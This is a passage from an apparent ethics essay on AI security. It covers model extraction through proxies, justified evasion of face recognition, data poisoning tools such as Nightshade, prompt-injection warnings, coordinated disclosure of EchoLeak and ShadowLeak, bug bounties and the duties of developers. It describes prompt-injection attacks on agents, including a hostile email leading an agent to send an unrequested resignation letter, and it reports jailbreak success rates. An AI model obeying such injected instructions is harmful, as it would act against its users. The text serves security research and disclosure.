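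Some costs fall on people who trigger a filter by accident. Xu reports that Anthropic's new classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests, and that on 24 September 2026 the company resumed charging for requests blocked by safeguards this accurate. The charge discourages attackers from trying repeatedly. But at a rate of 0.1%, Anthropic would refuse and bill for a thousand of every million honest requests. The sums are probably small, and a refund on request would remove most of the unfairness.

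Anthropic can also require suspicious users to prove their identity. This makes fraudulent accounts harder to create, but Anthropic then has to collect more personal documents, which someone may later steal. A developer shouldn't protect its model by creating a new risk for the people whose data it holds, so it should delete the documents once it has checked them, unless the law requires it to keep them.

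### The users whose conversations are taken

Model extraction also harms people more directly. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and many people there and elsewhere reach American models through proxies, resellers that pass requests on through their own accounts. According to Anthropic, the operators often save their customers' conversations without telling them and sell the transcripts to companies that train models. SenseTime bought such transcripts, and MiniMax set up its own proxy through a shell company that doesn't disclose the connection.

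Other users never chose a proxy. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly sent Claude requests meant for its own Kimi model, showed the customers Claude's answers, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. It forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. DeepSeek did the same with selected customers who used certain programming tools. Xiaomi replayed its users' saved conversations through Claude to produce training data. The conversations sent to Claude in these ways contained names, email addresses and company information from hundreds of people, in at least a dozen languages. One engineer, who believed they were using Kimi, exposed internal code and working passwords from several large Chinese companies.

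The companies that saved, sold or forwarded the conversations bear most of the blame, because they deceived their own customers. Someone who knowingly uses an unauthorised reseller accepts some risk, such as losing access without warning, but hardly agrees to the sale of a conversation about their health. The Kimi customers didn't accept even that risk, since they had no reason to think another company was involved.

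The developer of the original model still owes something to people who use it through resellers. It can't control what a reseller saves, and Martindale describes buying other people's conversations as much harder to stop than a direct attack. But it can look for resellers, close their accounts, and warn the public that unofficial access may not be private. It should also consider whether its restrictions drive people to resellers. Anthropic gives national security as its reason for not selling in China, and that may be a sufficient reason, but the company should also weigh the privacy of the people who turn to proxies.

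The developer also holds the conversations once they reach it. Anthropic's report describes what particular users were doing, including the contents of a surveillance archive and the plans of a technology company, so a person or system at Anthropic must have examined their requests. Investigating an attack is a legitimate reason to examine the conversations, but not to keep them indefinitely or train on them, because these people never chose to send Anthropic anything.

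## When evading or extracting is justified

Using an evasion attack to get a phishing page past a filter is clearly wrong, but using one to fool a government's face recognition cameras on the way to a peaceful protest may not be. If some attacks are justified, a developer that makes a system harder to attack can harm people it owes a duty of care.

### Who benefits when a system resists attack

The best-known argument that evasion can be justified comes from *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020). The paper starts from James C. Scott's idea of legibility. States have long replaced complicated local customs, such as ways of naming people or holding land, with standard records that officials can read from a distance. Face recognition makes a crowd legible in the same way, on a scale that no police force could match by eye. People in the crowd usually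 can't opt out and may have no vote on the system, so evasion may be one of their few means of resistance. A defence against evasion takes that means away from them and from criminals alike, because the system can't distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber.

Defences can also lead to more intrusive surveillance. Albert and colleagues imagine protesters who cover their faces, and a state that responds with software that recognises partly hidden faces. The protesters turn to specially patterned clothing and then to 3D-printed glasses, so the state switches to identifying people by their irises or the way they walk. Albert and colleagues admit that the example may seem far-fetched. A determined state might also have adopted gait recognition anyway, so the example shows only that hardening a system carries this risk.

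Tuovinen and Halunen, who found few recorded attacks with victims, conclude that ethics guidelines usually treat security as a way to protect something else, such as safety or privacy. They cite a survey of 84 guidelines that identified eleven common principles, and security was not one of them. Security can also conflict with other principles. For example, people may need explanations of an AI system's decisions in order to contest them, but the methods that provide those explanations also make the system easier to attack. And when the operator and the people it watches have different but legitimate interests, security for one can be a loss for the other.

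These arguments apply only where a system is used to monitor, sort or control people who have little say in how it works. They don't justify hijacking a stranger's email assistant, which nobody has a legitimate interest in doing.

### What researchers assumed about attackers

A follow-up study, *Adversarial for Good?* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2021), examined whether researchers took such cases into account. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required authors to include an impact statement describing the wider effects of their work, good and bad. Albert and colleagues searched the titles of all 1,918 accepted papers for terms such as "robust" and "attack", and kept the 91 of 154 matches that dealt with attacks on models or defences against them. Of these, 88 had an impact statement. At least two of the study's four authors read each paper, settling disagreements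 by discussion, and they looked for two assumptions in particular.

| Assumption | Statements that made it | Statements that did not | Impossible to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness is good whatever the system is for | 62 | 11 | 15 |
| Attackers are bad and defenders are good | 38 | 8 | 42 |

The study attributes both assumptions to most of these researchers. The first count supports this, but the second covers only 43% of the statements. Among the 46 statements clear enough to judge, the share is 83%, but the researchers who wrote the other 42 could hold any view. Many researchers may also have treated the statement as a formality, since 58 of the 88 mainly repeated the paper's conclusions or plans for future work. Two of the people judging the statements had also written the 2020 argument, and the sample comes from one conference in one year. The study is still good evidence that researchers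 rarely asked in print whether a system deserved protection.

### The protester and the suspect

Russian authorities used face recognition to identify, locate and arrest Nikolay Glukhin after he held a peaceful one-man demonstration in the Moscow underground. In *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated his rights to private life and freedom of expression. The court warned that such arrests could discourage others from protesting, and required detailed rules and strong safeguards for face recognition, especially when police use it live.

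If Glukhin had worn something that defeated the cameras, he would have prevented a violation of his rights without putting anyone in danger. He would have had a much stronger case for evasion than someone who alters a road sign to protest against self-driving cars, because the altered sign could cause a crash.

The suspect is a harder case, partly because the Moscow police considered Glukhin a suspect too, so being a suspect doesn't settle whether evasion is justified. Suppose instead that police are looking for a man suspected of murder, under a law that limits such searches and lets courts review them. If he wears the same disguise, he obstructs a legitimate search and may leave other people in danger. If he is innocent, he can defend himself in court, which is a fairer way to settle the matter than evading the cameras.

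Most people who want to avoid face recognition are neither protesters nor suspects. Tuovinen and Halunen accept that deliberately confusing a system run by legitimate authorities under democratic control could count as malicious, but add that someone who isn't hiding a crime can claim to be opting out of data collection they never agreed to. This claim is convincing on an ordinary street, where people have no general duty to be identifiable, but weak at a border, where officials have good reason to check who is entering.

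A method that helps protesters evade face recognition also helps suspects evade it, though perhaps not by much. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), which presents a way of painting faces to defeat face recognition, argues that criminals could hide their identities more simply and effectively by covering their faces. The method's stated purpose is to make mass surveillance more expensive, not to make anyone completely anonymous.

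People who distribute evasion tools also have duties to their users. Albert, Delano and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Testing in the Real World*, reviewed seven papers on hats, clothing and glasses that hide people from cameras. The largest reported physical test involved ten people, and two papers tested only one person. Activists had already approached several of the reviewers about using these techniques in dangerous situations. A protester who trusts a T-shirt that worked on one researcher may be arrested, so anyone who promotes an evasion tool owes it to users to tell them how little it has been tested.

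### The artist and the poisoned image

Artists can use Nightshade, a free tool from the University of Chicago, to alter their pictures before posting them online. This is poisoning rather than evasion, but it raises the same question of self-defence. The altered picture looks almost unchanged to a person, but to a model in training it resembles something else. If enough pictures labelled "car" resemble cows to the model, it learns to draw a cow when a user asks for a car. In tests reported in *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023), 50 such images were often enough to do this to Stable Diffusion XL, a popular image generator.

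The justification is that artists have no better protection. A website can ask the programs that collect training data to stay away, usually through a file called robots.txt, but Shan and colleagues point out that nobody can enforce the request or reliably check whether a company obeyed it. Artists interviewed or surveyed for *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) doubted that AI companies would respect such a file, given how the companies had already used their work. Artists could take their work offline, but then customers couldn't find it either. MediaNama (2024) reports that the University of Chicago team says Nightshade is meant to make unlicensed training more expensive, not to break models.

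Ben Zhao, who leads the Nightshade project, has compared the tool to putting hot sauce in your lunch so that nobody steals it from the office fridge, according to The Week's *Nightshade*. The comparison answers the objection that using Nightshade is like illegal hacking, which Breen reports in *This Free Tool 'Poisons' AI Models*. An artist who alters their own picture on their own website hasn't broken into anything. But the comparison fails in another respect, because only the thief eats the lunch, whereas Shan and colleagues say that Nightshade changes the model for all users, so everyone gets wrong pictures. The damage also spreads to related subjects, so poisoning "dog" spoils "puppy" and "husky" as well.

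In the most alarming test of Nightshade, a tool that artists can use to poison their images, poisoning 250 subjects with 100 images each left the model unable to produce meaningful pictures of anything. But the experiments updated Stable Diffusion XL on only 50,000 clean images, so the 25,000 poisoned ones would have made up a third of the data. The same study found that an attack needs poisoned images equal to about 2% of the clean images on its subject. For example, if 0.1% of a collection of 600 million pictures concern dogs, it has 600,000 clean pictures of them, and the attack would need about 12,000 poisoned ones. A single artist is therefore unlikely to do much harm to a large model's users or to deter its developer, so Nightshade works better when many artists use it together in protest than when one uses it in self-defence.

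Self-defence normally has to be necessary, proportionate and aimed at the person responsible for the threat. Nightshade comes reasonably close to meeting these conditions when artists use it on their own work, because a company that licenses its training pictures avoids most of the damage, and a wrongly generated picture rarely injures anyone. The case for Poison Fountain, a service that feeds false text and faulty code to data-collecting programs, is much weaker. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found made-up facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of its code samples. Yet 93.6% of the samples passed a public filter for training data, compared with 95.0% of genuine code. Output from Poison Fountain and similar tools has already reached Common Crawl, from which many developers take training data.

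A programmer who receives faulty code from a poisoned model has done nothing to the website that served the poison. The website's owner could block AI crawlers instead, as over a million customers of the internet company Cloudflare had chosen to do by July 2025. Blocking doesn't stop every crawler, but it protects the site's content without planting errors that may hurt a stranger. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), a paper on how poisoned datasets could produce fraudulent research, declines to advocate indirect poisoning "under any circumstances". That is sensible for scientific data, where patients may depend on the results, but it seems too strict for an artist's own drawings.

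### The researcher who attacks to prove a leak

Extraction can reveal wrongdoing that a company would rather hide. "Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning" (Albert et al., 2020) describes someone who suspects that a face recognition company trained on their photograph. That person could use membership inference to find out whether they have grounds to sue. The paper also suggests that copying a lender's model may be one of the only ways to find out whether it penalises applicants for their race or gender.

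The credit case is fairly easy to defend if the researcher uses invented applicants and doesn't sell the copy. Proving that a model leaks medical records is harder to defend, because the researcher has to make it leak one, and the patient may object as much to a researcher seeing it as to a thief seeing it. The researcher should therefore use their own records or those of volunteers where possible. If they can only show the leak with other people's data, they should stop as soon as they have enough evidence, because exposing a hundred patients is hard to justify when exposing one would have proved the leak. They should also keep the data secret and tell the developer.

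Differential privacy, a defence against extraction, limits membership inference by everyone, including a patient trying to prove that a hospital's contractor used their record without permission. Weakening the defence would help that patient but reduce privacy for all the others. A developer can avoid this conflict by keeping the defence and giving people another way to get the answer, such as letting an independent auditor search the training data. If the developer refuses every such request, the case for an attack is stronger.

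### Whether a developer can choose who gets through

A protester can't identify themselves to the camera, as an auditor could to a developer, without defeating the purpose. The strongest reply to Albert and colleagues is therefore that a developer can't make a system weak only against people with good intentions. Huanrui Yang and colleagues make a similar point about research in one of the impact statements in the 2021 study, observing that no method for improving robustness works only in beneficial applications. A flaw that hides a protester may also hide a stalker whom a court has banned from a building. If the flaw lets one person pass for another, the police may stop an innocent stranger.

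Lawful authorities may also have a claim to a system that works. In its guidance on peaceful assembly, the United Nations accepts that surveillance can protect the public by detecting threats of violence, although it can also violate participants' rights. According to Cocito (2024), the court in *Glukhin v. Russia* considered face recognition highly intrusive but not in itself incompatible with fundamental rights. An authority that follows clear rules, answers to the courts and has a serious need can reasonably ask for a system that printed glasses won't defeat.

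The reply shows that a developer shouldn't leave flaws in a product and hope that the right people find them, but not that the developer must supply or strengthen the product for every customer. In the 2020 paper, Albert and colleagues recommend that companies investigate how customers will use a system, refuse governments with poor human rights records, and never help to harden a system against people whose rights it threatens. They concede that voluntary rules have done little to stop authoritarian governments from abusing spyware. A refused customer may also buy from a competitor, but that possibility doesn't excuse a developer for making the sale, just as Andy's bullet didn't excuse Jill.

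One of their proposals could backfire. They suggest that products should record how customers use them and what attacks they face, and shut down if they detect misuse. If the customer holds those records, the records become a list of the people who tried to avoid recognition. The developer should keep the records from the customer and leave out anything that could identify those people.

### What this changes in the developer's duties

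A developer owes people robustness against evasion only if the system's use is defensible. If a state uses face recognition to punish peaceful protest, making it harder to fool increases the harm, and the developer owes it to the protesters to stop supplying and maintaining it. The duty to resist extraction applies even when the system's use is indefensible. A surveillance system may hold the faces and movements of thousands of people, who would be worse off if criminals could also take that data. As long as the data exists, the developer should protect it from theft, whether or not it thinks evading the cameras is justified.

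Face recognition can fall on both sides of this line. When ID.me compares an applicant's face with the photograph on their licence, robustness protects the person a fraudster is trying to impersonate. Robustness mainly serves the operator when a camera compares everyone in a square with a police database, and its value then depends on what the operator is doing. A developer that sells both functions can make identity checks more robust for every customer and supply crowd matching only to customers whose use of it the developer has examined.

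Developers and operators may also owe something to people who evade a system for good reasons. An operator shouldn't treat a disguise as evidence of a crime, and a developer shouldn't use pictures of disguised protesters to train the next version to recognize them. A developer should also let people opt out without attacking the system, wherever the system's purpose allows it.

Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) built LightShed, software that detects images poisoned with Nightshade, a tool artists use to deter AI training on their work. In tests, it detected 99.98% of the poisoned images without flagging any clean ones, and it could remove the poison so that a model could train on the pictures. According to the University of Cambridge, the researchers wanted to warn artists that their protection was weak and to encourage better tools. A developer has a good reason to use the detector,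 because it owes its users a model that draws what they ask for. But it can protect them just as well by discarding the poisoned pictures. If it cleans the pictures and trains on them anyway, it overrides a refusal that the artist has made about as clear as possible.

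## Telling users about weaknesses, repairing them and making amends

Some attacks will succeed even when a developer has taken every precaution it owes. The people at risk still need the developer to warn them beforehand and to repair weaknesses as it learns of them. Anyone harmed by an attack may also need the developer's help, whether or not the developer was at fault.

### What a useful warning contains

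A warning is useful if it helps users decide what to do, such as whether to connect a bank account to an assistant. To decide, they need to know which function creates the danger, what an attacker could do through it, roughly how often attacks succeed in tests, and what they can switch off. Many chatbots carry a notice that AI can make mistakes, but this applies to every answer, so it gives users no reason to be more careful with a stranger's email than with a recipe.

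OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) is a step towards warnings of this kind. Since February 2026, OpenAI has put an "Elevated Risk" label on certain functions of ChatGPT, its browser Atlas and its coding assistant Codex. In Codex, the label appears beside the setting that gives the assistant internet access, with an explanation of what changes, what could go wrong and when the access is appropriate. Users see it while deciding whether to allow access, so it is far more useful than a clause in the terms of service. But the announcement gives no attack success rates, and OpenAI alone decides when a function is safe enough to lose its label.

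A warning also helps more if there is a safer alternative. OpenAI's optional Lockdown Mode limits or turns off live web browsing, agents and other functions that an attacker could use to get data out. It became available to organisations in February but to personal accounts only in June. OpenAI says most people don't need it.

OpenAI's advice to Atlas users is harder to follow. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) recommends keeping the agent logged out of websites where possible, checking its requests for confirmation, and avoiding broad instructions such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". This is sensible, but many people want an agent so that they can give it broad instructions. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) was describing the company's new agents, called dots, as "built to handle everything".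 The newer model resists attacks better, which may justify some of the change. But a company that advertises an agent for open-ended work can't fairly call users careless for using it that way.

### The figures developers publish

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish measured rates of prompt injection, but users who see only one figure can misjudge the risk. On an internal test with an automated attacker, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23%, so failures fell from about one in 27 to one in 480. On Gray Swan's benchmark, however, an attacker had an 8.5% chance of succeeding against the same model within 15 attempts. That is about forty times the failure rate on the internal test, mainly because the benchmark allows repeated attempts and uses attacks that had already worked on other models.

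Averages across tasks can mislead too. Claude Fable 5.1's rate on Gray Swan's benchmark was 1.0% within 15 attempts, but Anthropic also reports 0.0% for tool use, 0.3% for coding and 4.1% for operating a computer through its screen. Someone who wants an agent to click through websites and forms needs the 4.1% figure.

Both companies put these results in system cards, the technical reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's is more than 200 pages long, so few users will find the figure that concerns them. Anthropic did better when it introduced a browser extension in August 2025. Willison (2025) credited the company with devoting most of the announcement to security risks, including that attacks had succeeded in 23.6% of 123 test cases before it added further protections. People could read this before deciding whether to install the extension. A developer could do the same for every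 risky function by putting one relevant figure from the system card next to the switch that turns it on.

None of this helps people whose messages are in a user's inbox or whose details are in the training data, because they can't switch anything off.

### Whether a warning helps attackers

Fear of telling criminals where to attack is a poor reason for a developer to keep quiet about the general risk of prompt injection, because criminals can already read about it. Fortune (2025) reports that soon after Atlas came out, several researchers showed how a few words hidden in a document could manipulate its agent. Brave, which makes a rival browser, warned that all AI browsers were vulnerable to attacks of this kind.

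A newly discovered weakness is more difficult. Suppose an agent has 100,000 users and the developer needs a month to repair it. If the developer says nothing, attackers will find the weakness themselves and harm 1% of users, or 1,000 people. If it publishes a warning, more attackers will hear of the weakness and the rate will double to 2%, but only among people who keep using the agent. If half the users stop, there will be 1,000 victims either way. If 70% stop there will be 600, and if only 20% stop there will be 1,600. In general, write r for the rate of harm without a warning, r′ for the higher rate with one, and s for the share of users who protect themselves. The warning reduces the number of victims when

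(1 − s) × r′ < r.

A warning can reduce total harm and still be unfair, because anyone who misses it now faces twice the risk. The developer should therefore contact users directly and not rely on a blog post. It is often better to switch off the dangerous function until the repair is ready and tell users why, because this also protects people who never read the message. This isn't always possible, since a hospital may depend on the function.

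The developer can also describe the consequences of an attack without giving its method, and save further detail until after the repair. OpenAI did something like this with Atlas. OpenAI's automated tests found that a hostile email could make the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI published this example after retraining the agent. The example gives users a much better idea of the danger than a general notice that the agent can make mistakes.

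### EchoLeak, from report to repair

Security researchers have a standard procedure for this dilemma, known as coordinated disclosure:

1. The person who finds a weakness reports it privately to the company, with enough evidence to reproduce it.
2. The company confirms the weakness and repairs it within an agreed period, often 90 days.
3. The researcher and the company publish what happened, so that users can judge whether it affected them and other companies can look for the same weakness.

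A deadline for publication stops a company from keeping a report of a weakness secret indefinitely, while the delay until then gives it time to protect users before criminals can read about the weakness.

EchoLeak, the 2025 weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, went through all three steps. Copilot could read any email or file available to the employee using it. According to *EchoLeak* (2025), an attacker needed no account at the employee's company and only had to send an email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, the answer could carry confidential material to the attacker. Copilot had several defences, including a classifier meant to detect prompt injection, but they did not stop the attack.

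Aim Security reported the weakness to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished repairing it in May, and the details became public in June. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, higher than the 7.5 given by the US government's National Vulnerability Database, and reported no known attacks on customers. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so the company could repair it for everyone at once without customers having to install anything.

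The repair took longer than the usual 90 days, but Microsoft did not play down the weakness, and its disclosure let customers and competitors learn from it. Customers still had to trust Microsoft's statement that it knew of no attacks. Users may be unable to check such statements themselves. With ShadowLeak, a related weakness in ChatGPT's Deep Research function, the stolen data was sent from OpenAI's servers, so the theft might not appear in the user's browser or their employer's security records. A developer has a stronger duty to keep adequate records and tell the victims when only it can detect an attack.

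### Why coordinated disclosure fits AI poorly

A programmer can often repair an ordinary software flaw by changing a few lines of code, then check that the attack no longer works. Retraining a model usually only makes the attack less likely to succeed. This makes it unclear when the repair period ends, and a company could use that uncertainty to postpone publication for years. A reasonable answer is to keep the deadline and publish the remaining attack success rate, leaving out details that would mainly help attackers.

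A weakness can affect many companies' models at once. If a researcher reports a jailbreak to one developer and publishes when that developer is ready, the others may still be exposed. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) says that Nicholas Boucher and colleagues reported a weakness to several providers of language software, and most did not repair it at the time. When a product is built on another company's model, the researcher may not know which model it uses or whom to tell.

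Piao and colleagues examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies and found that 36% had no channel for reporting weaknesses. Only 48 companies mentioned AI weaknesses, and their policies often excluded some kinds. The table shows how often these policies accepted or excluded several kinds of weakness.

| Weakness | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
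| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Inference about training data | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |

The counts are small, and a company whose policy doesn't mention AI may still accept a report. But the counts suggest that companies are more willing to accept reports of model copying, which threatens their own property, than of jailbreaks, which mostly threaten other people. Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they may be impossible to prevent completely and because a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". The first is a fair reason not to promise a repair, but a company could still accept the report. The second overlooks third parties, since a fraudster can use an answer from their own session against someone else.

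*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes a better system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. Researchers would use a standard report form and follow shared rules of conduct. Developers would run disclosure programmes that cover a broad range of flaws, not just conventional security problems, and would protect researchers who follow the rules. A coordination centre would pass each report to every developer and other organisation it concerns.

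The centre would solve the problem of weaknesses that many models share, and a standard form would make reports easier to compare. But criminals would want to steal the centre's collection of working attacks, so it would need strong security and should delete those attacks once it has passed them on. Competing companies might also hesitate to share their weaknesses through it. Companies that build products on other developers' models could take a simpler step now. Piao and colleagues recommend that they either forward reports or name the models they use, so that researchers know whom to contact.

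### Bounties and protection for researchers

Many companies pay rewards, called bug bounties, to people who report weaknesses. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public bounty for AI safety problems (OpenAI, 2026). It covers prompt injections that make a user's agent do something harmful or leak sensitive information, if the attack works at least half the time. Jailbreaks are generally out of scope, although OpenAI sometimes runs private programmes for particular dangers, such as biological weapons.

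The 50% threshold saves staff from investigating attacks they can't reproduce. It also excludes an attack that works one time in ten, which would compromise about a hundred agents if someone emailed it to a thousand. A developer could keep the threshold for payment but still accept reports of less reliable attacks, especially when the possible harm is severe.

Other companies' terms vary. A July comparison of several developers by the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that Anthropic offered up to $25,000 in certain high-risk areas for a universal jailbreak, which works across many forbidden requests. Google's programme covered prompt attacks, training-data extraction and model theft but not jailbreaks, and DeepSeek had no comparable programme.

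Researchers also need protection from the companies they help. The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes anyone who "exceeds authorized access" to a computer and obtains information from it. Federal appeals courts disagreed about what the phrase meant when Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues analysed the law in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020). Four held that a user could break the law by using permitted access for an improper purpose, such as one forbidden by the terms of service. Three held that the user had to get past a technical barrier.

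Siva Kumar and colleagues thought a researcher who only sends queries from an ordinary account was unlikely to break the law with an evasion attack, on either view. They thought membership inference, model inversion and model extraction might break it on the broad view, because terms of service often forbid reverse engineering. They predicted that the Supreme Court would choose the narrow view in *Van Buren v. United States*, and argued that this would improve security because strict terms deter honest researchers more than criminals.

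The Supreme Court rejected the improper-purpose test in June 2021, but left open whether a limit on access must be technical or can also come from a contract. In May 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. These changes make extraction research considerably safer, but a company can still close a researcher's account or sue them for breach of contract. Research on bias or harmful output may also fall outside the department's definition of security research.

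The law also forbids intentionally damaging a computer by sending it code or commands, a rule *Van Buren* did not address. Siva Kumar and colleagues thought the rule could cover queries that make a model perform a task its developer never intended. A court might view prompt injection the same way, so researchers are safest testing with the company's permission.

Companies can remove much of this uncertainty with a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow stated rules. Piao and colleagues found safe-harbour clauses in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of the others. In total, about 54 of the 264 companies, or one in five, had such a clause. In July 2023 leading developers promised the White House to encourage outsiders to report weaknesses. Almost a year later, the Federation of American Scientists found that few offered concrete protection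 for good-faith research, and it urged Congress to create a safe harbour by law.

A developer that relies on outside researchers to find dangers to its users has good reason to promise voluntarily not to sue those researchers. The promise should also rule out closing their accounts, because a researcher without an account can't test the repair. A developer can still reasonably refuse to protect someone who reads strangers' emails when a test account would have proved the same point.

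### How long a developer owes repairs

A developer that hosts its own model can repair it for everyone, as OpenAI did when it sent a retrained agent to all Atlas users. But business customers often stay on an older model because they have built and tested their products around it. In the Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 27.0% of the time against OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol, about three times the rate for GPT-6 Astra. Older models can also become more dangerous as attack tools improve. OpenAI says its previous models are highly vulnerable to GPT-Red, the automated attacker it built to train newer ones, and criminals may eventually build similar tools.

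A developer that keeps offering an older model should tell customers how it compares with the current one. It should also keep updating the filters and permissions around the model, which it can often do without changing the model's behaviour in ordinary use.

On Goodin's account of vulnerability, the duty to repair should last as long as people depend on the developer for protection. This includes the whole time the developer sells or hosts the model. It may end support after that, provided it gives people enough time to switch to another model. A person can change chatbots in an afternoon, but a hospital may need a year to choose and test another diagnostic model. A car may stay on the road for fifteen years, and its owner can't replace the image classifier. The carmaker should support the classifier for roughly the car's normal life, since the pedestrians at risk had no say in when support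 would end.

Shutting down a hosted model prevents further attacks on it, but the service may still hold saved conversations and permission to read users' email. The developer should cancel those permissions and delete data it no longer needs.

A developer can't shut down a model whose weights are public. It can release a repaired version, put a warning on the old one, and tell the companies it knows are hosting copies before it publishes the details. These steps don't help people whose providers never update, and attackers can use a public description of the weakness for as long as old copies are running. If the weakness is a memorised address, the new version won't remove it from copies that people have already downloaded. The developer should then at least tell the person whose address it is.

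A student who publishes a small open model needn't maintain it for years, but should say at the start that they won't repair it. A large company that encourages businesses to build on its open model owes them more, because it has invited them to depend on the model.

### Amends when the developer was not at fault

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. People would think badly of the driver if he felt no worse than a bystander and didn't want to do something for the family. Joel Feinberg described a hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into an empty cabin and burns the owner's furniture to survive. The hiker is justified, but still owes the owner for the furniture.

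A developer whose well-protected system is defeated by a new attack resembles the driver, because it didn't intend the harm. It is also a little like the hiker, because it has benefited from an activity that harmed someone else. The comparison isn't exact, since a criminal carried out the attack and owes the victim more than anyone else does. But victims often can't find the criminal, and the developer may be the only other party that knows what happened.

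The most urgent duty is to notify people, because they can't change a password or warn their bank if they don't know about a theft. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets deadlines for reporting some exploited flaws, but the moral duty to notify doesn't depend on the law. It extends to everyone the attack has harmed, including people who were never customers. If an assistant forwarded an inbox to a stranger, the people who wrote the messages may have lost as much privacy as the inbox's owner.

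To identify the people who sent the stolen messages, the developer may have to read the messages, which invades the senders' privacy again. It can reduce the intrusion by giving the account holder a list of the affected messages and a notice to pass on to the senders. If the account holder doesn't pass it on, or if the danger is serious, the developer should contact the senders itself. If the attacker extracted training data, the developer can search its records of the attacker's queries for names and addresses, and use those details only to send the notice.

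An apology should match the developer's responsibility. If the developer ignored an easy precaution, it should admit that and say what it will change. If it took every reasonable precaution, it can still express regret and explain what happened, but an admission of fault would be false. If the developer blames a "sophisticated attacker" without describing its own precautions, victims can't judge whether it did enough.

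The developer may also be able to give practical help that nobody else can. It can restore deleted files, cancel the agent's access to other accounts, and give victims records to show a bank or the police. It should provide a person to talk to, since someone whose assistant has just emptied their bank account is unlikely to trust another assistant to fix the problem. This help is a small burden compared with the harm, so the developer owes it whether or not it was at fault.

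Compensation without fault is more controversial. It makes the developer pay for something it could not reasonably have prevented, and the contractualist objection to open-ended liability applies. A small developer might also go bankrupt after one unlucky attack and leave most victims unpaid. In its favor, the developer and its customers benefit from the product and can share the cost of an attack more easily than a single victim can bear it.

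The earlier email assistant example strengthens the case for paying. The developer was not obliged to add the reviewer, a second model that would have cost $200,000 a year to prevent $100,000 in expected losses. If the developer leaves the reviewer out and compensates people for those losses, it still saves $100,000 a year on average, and the victims recover their money. If it doesn't compensate them, it keeps the whole saving at their expense. This argument works best for financial losses, because money can't fully make up for a serious injury or the exposure of a medical record.

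Bystanders who gained nothing from the product and never accepted its risks have the strongest claim to compensation when the developer was not at fault. The claim is weaker for a user who was clearly warned and chose a riskier setting over a safer one. A volunteer who gives away a small program should tell users about its weaknesses and give whatever help they can, but should hardly be expected to spend their savings on compensation.

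## How responsibility is divided among the organisations involved

Most AI products pass through several companies before reaching users. One company trains the model, another builds a product on it, and a third puts the product to use. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) explains that the chain can also include firms that supply data or computing power. When an attack succeeds, each company can blame the others, and the victim may never have heard of most of them.

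### The problem of many hands

When many people contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for the result. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson (1980) named this the problem of many hands in *The Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He was writing about officials, but the same problem arises between companies.

The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish responsibility voids from fragmented responsibility. In a responsibility void, several people's actions combine to cause an outcome for which none of them is responsible. In fragmented responsibility, different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. A void is worse for victims than fragmentation because nobody owes them even an explanation.

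Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, returns to her argument that computers create four barriers to accountability: many hands, treating bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer as if it were a person, and using licence terms to own software while denying liability for it. All four can appear after a prompt injection. The developer may say that no defence is complete, the company that built the product may say that the model misbehaved, and both may point to their terms of service.

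### Preventing harm and answering for it

Being responsible for a harm can mean having the job of preventing it or deserving blame for it. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people also often confuse responsibility with liability, which is a legal duty to pay.

The duty to prevent harm and the blame for it can fall on different people. A company that buys an AI product from a bankrupt rival has to repair the product's weaknesses, even though it isn't to blame for them. If an engineer hid a bad test result and then resigned, the engineer is to blame but can no longer repair anything. Several people can also be deliberately given the same duty of prevention, as when two nurses check the same dose, whereas blame depends on what each person did.

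Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, proposes that an organisation first make particular people responsible for prevention. They would watch for flaws in how the organisation works and correct them or recommend corrections. If they neglected this job, it would be clear whom to blame, even if many others had contributed to the disaster. The overseers need to be independent and well informed, but Thompson admits that these aims conflict, because the people who know an organisation best often depend on friends inside it. He also sees the irony of adding more people to solve a problem that arises because many are already involved.

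The proposal is harder to apply to a chain of companies, since no single firm can appoint an overseer for all of them. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that companies see little of the chain beyond their own contract partners, a limit it describes as an "accountability horizon". It also cites research by Widder and Nafus showing that guidelines for responsible AI often assume central control that engineers in these chains don't have. Each company can still name someone to oversee its own part, and contracts can specify who must test the parts together.

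### Five principles that can conflict

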